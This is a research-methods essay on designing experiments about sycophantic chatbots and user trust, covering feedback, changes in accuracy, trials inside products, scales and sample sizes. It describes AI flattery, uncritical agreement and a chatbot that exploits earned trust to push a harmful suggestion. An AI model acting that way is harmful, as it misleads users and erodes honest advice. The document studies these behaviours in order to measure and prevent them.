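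The 2018 study suggests a reason to expect a difference. In one of its models, people who get no feedback take an adviser's agreement as proof that the adviser is right. If people do reason this way, they should prefer the agreeable adviser in the 20-question example when they get no feedback, and rate the two about equally when they do.

Feedback also teaches people about the subject and their own fallibility, and either could change how much advice they take. To account for this, researchers could test people on new questions and include a group that studies the same correct answers before using the chatbot. If feedback is delayed, people may forget what the chatbot advised, so half of the delayed group could see a reminder of that advice beside the correct answer. If trust falls only in that half, forgetting probably explains why it did not fall in the other.

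Predictions suit this research because nobody has to withhold a known answer. If people ask a chatbot about next week's weather or football results, they must wait to find out whether it was right. With other questions, researchers should withhold corrections only where a mistake can do no harm. Universities could run either kind of study cheaply.

### Changing accuracy partway through a longer trial

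A multi-week trial could show how quickly trust falls when a chatbot becomes less accurate. Everyone would begin with a reliable chatbot, either agreeable or neutral, and some would secretly get a less accurate one after two weeks. Suppose a week after the change, trust has fallen by 15 points in the neutral group and 5 in the agreeable group. If trust is down 20 points in both groups a month later, agreeableness slowed the correction. If it is still down only 5 points in the agreeable group, agreeableness prevented most of the correction.

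Some participants should get a chatbot whose accuracy improves, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. Others should get one whose accuracy stays the same. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a friendly manner faded over a month, and without an unchanged group researchers could mistake this fading for a response to errors. Changing the accuracy on different days for different people would also help separate its effect from the effects of news about AI or growing boredom with the study.

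The result would mean little if people never ran into the errors. Researchers could include a few checkable questions every day and reveal the answers the next day. They would also need to follow up with people who drop out, since those who notice the decline may be the first to leave.

Making a chatbot worse on purpose is acceptable only for tasks with no important consequences. The consent form could say that accuracy may vary, which would make participants warier, but by the same amount in every group. Kirk and colleagues' trial had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare. Its team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so a trial of this length doesn't need an AI company to run it.

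### Experiments inside real products

People in a trial know they are in one. To study ordinary use, researchers could use updates that reach some countries before others. They would compare the changes in the two groups, as with free and paying users during the GPT-4o rollback. This method is called difference-in-differences.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method to study an AI writing tool. The researchers compared the United States, Great Britain and Canada with Australia, where petitions had followed similar trends before the tool was introduced. They found that the tool changed the petitions' text but not their success. A study of agreeable AI could similarly find that users challenge the chatbot less often but make decisions that are no worse.

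A model update usually changes several things at once. If the new model is friendlier but also faster and more accurate, a rise in trust could be entirely earned. A company could avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and randomly assigning users to different default personalities. It would still have to test each personality on the same questions, because changing a model's manner can change its accuracy.

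Users can switch personalities, so researchers should compare everyone by the default they were assigned. Say 80% of people with an agreeable default keep it, while 10% of those with a plain default switch to the agreeable one. The difference in use is 70 percentage points. If the share who act on wrong advice is 1.4 percentage points higher in the first group, the effect on people who would keep whichever default they were given is about 1.4 / 0.7, or 2 percentage points. This assumes that the default affects people only through the personality they end up using.

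Some of the outcome data would have to come from outside the chat. A company could check whether code still worked a month later or, with permission, ask people whether they followed a piece of advice and how it turned out. Records of purchases, exams or medical treatment would be more informative, but linking them to private conversations requires explicit consent and strict security.

Studies of real products can include enough users to detect rare harm. If an agreeable personality raised the share of people with some serious problem from 0.05% to 0.06%, a study would need roughly 860,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only studies of real products can also test the product itself. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models in their consumer apps with the same models through the developer interface that experimenters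 normally use. The difference reported in its title suggests that laboratory results may not carry over to the apps.

Only the developer can assign chatbot personalities to users or provide complete logs, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Outside researchers could write the analysis plan in advance and run it inside the company's systems without taking any conversations out. The company would first have to agree to publication, whatever the result. To stay within ethical limits, the study could compare the company's existing default with a less agreeable version, so that no one's chatbot becomes more sycophantic for research.

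### Testing resistance to a harmful suggestion

To test whether a chatbot could win people's trust by being agreeable and then exploit it, researchers would have people use a chatbot for several sessions. The chatbot would be either agreeable or neutral, and its accuracy would be either good or mediocre. Every chatbot would then make the same bad suggestion in the same words. Another group would get the same suggestion from a chatbot they had never used.

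In an invented example, 40% of people accept the suggestion from an unfamiliar chatbot, and the same share accept it from a neutral, mediocre one. The figure rises to 45% if the chatbot has only been charming, 55% if it has only been accurate, and 70% if it has been both. Charm therefore adds 5 points when the chatbot has been mediocre and 15 when it has been accurate. Accuracy also makes people vulnerable, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but only the points added by charm are evidence that someone could exploit unearned trust.

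Asking participants to rate their trust just before the suggestion would help show how charm worked. Charm might lead them to accept more bad advice without reporting more trust, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings could lower trust without reliably reducing influence.

The main weakness of this design is that people may become suspicious when a chatbot that has always agreed with them recommends something new. Researchers should therefore vary whether the suggestion fits or goes against what the person already wants. They should also adjust the suggestion beforehand until about half of people accept it from an unfamiliar chatbot, so that it is neither irresistible nor absurd.

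Akbulut and colleagues call it indefensible to cause real harm in such experiments. The suggestion could instead cost people a small bonus that the researchers later repay. Researchers also need to handle deception carefully before and after the experiment. Jones and colleagues told people in the consent form that some deception was necessary. Akbulut and colleagues explained the truth afterwards in a video and a written text, then required people to take a quiz to make sure they had understood. In studies of personal conflicts, researchers should also tell people, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, that the chatbot had been assigned its position and had not judged their case.

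University laboratories, government institutes and AI companies could run this test. Akbulut and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and other companies could copy that arrangement.

### What to compare an agreeable chatbot with

An ordinary chatbot already favours the user, so it is a poor neutral comparison. The accuracy-first version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* was closer to neutral, matching the user's view 54.8% of the time on one set of opinion questions, but its brisk manner meant that it also differed in tone. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues probably offers a better neutral chatbot, because it removed approval without changing the tone instructions.

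Experiments on advice also need a group that uses no AI and another that reads the same facts on a page. Without the reading group, researchers may attribute an effect to the chatbot's manner when its information caused it.

Experiments may need more than two levels of agreeableness. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, trust and perceived competence were highest at moderate levels of validation. An experiment that compared only the most critical and most sycophantic replies could find similar trust in both and miss the peak between them. Kirk and colleagues' method of adjusting a model's internal activity allows finer steps. They also placed commercial models on their scale, which ran from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Researchers can use such a score to choose levels that people actually encounter.

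### Measuring perceived sycophancy and trust

Researchers also have to check that participants noticed the intended differences, or deliberately establish that they did not. The Social Sycophancy Scale of Rehani and colleagues has eight items, which the team selected from an initial 30:

| Part of the scale | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it, or questioned the user's assumptions |
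| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, or tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Whether it was enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user |

Disagreeing and questioning lower a chatbot's sycophancy score on the scale. The scale's three parts can help researchers check whether an experiment changed praise without changing agreement. AI models that used the scale also gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, so researchers could have AI models screen thousands of conversations with it.

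Rehani and colleagues validated the scale only on onlookers, and it has no item on whether the agreement was deserved. A chatbot that supports a correct view scores as high on uncritical agreement as one that supports a mistake, so the scale can't replace questions with known answers. The five-level framework uses another short, six-item scale, on which scores rose with the intended level of sycophancy, most sharply between affirming replies and openly sycophantic ones.

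Ibrahim and colleagues' warning experiment measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which separates trust in a system's morals from trust in its performance. Some other trust scales partly measure attachment. One of Sun and Wang's trust items asked whether people would feel "a sense of personal loss" without the chatbot, which someone could feel about a companion whose advice they never took.

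Behaviour needs equally careful measurement. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which websites consenting participants visited. Of 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but because most of them checked either every time or never, a study would need many participants to detect an effect.

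### How many people these experiments need

The clearest effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial were about 0.2 standard deviations, and smaller ones could still matter across a billion users. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes four times as many people in total, because the researchers are comparing two differences, each with its own error. The table gives approximate totals for one measurement per person:

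| What the experiment compares | d = 0.2 | d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 790 | 1,400 |
| Two groups, allowing for 16% dropout | 930 | 1,660 |
| Two effects, across four groups | 3,140 | 5,580 |
| Two effects, allowing for 16% dropout | 3,720 | 6,620 |

In the last two rows, d is the difference between the two effects. The dropout figure is close to the 15.7% of chatbot users who dropped out of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

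Current experiments on combined effects are far smaller. Sun and Wang calculated that they needed at least 128 people to detect a "medium-sized" interaction between compliments and agreement, which here means that compliments change the effect of agreement by a full standard deviation. With the 224 people they used, the change would still have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

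Larger effects can be found with fewer people. The 14-point weakening in the first example would take about 1,340 people to detect if each made one decision, and fewer if each made several. But collecting more answers from each person is not a complete solution when the study uses only a few different questions. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, how often people resisted a wrong answer depended heavily on which of the six questions they were answering, so a result from those six may not hold for six others, however many people take the quiz.

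### What simulated users can contribute

Before an experiment begins, researchers can test the chatbot with AI models that play the user, which are much cheaper than thousands of volunteers. These tests can show whether the chatbot stays neutral under pressure, whether its accuracy changes with its tone, and whether it words a harmful suggestion the same way each time. Researchers can also simulate data to plan their sample, as Jones and colleagues did using results from a pilot study.

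Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in studies that measure trust. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and that tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation. A model may imitate what people write about trusting a chatbot without reproducing how a lonely or hurried person responds to one. It may also be sycophantic and give in too easily. Researchers could check a simulation by testing how well it predicts the results of an experiment on people that it has not seen, including how the effects change with feedback and over time.
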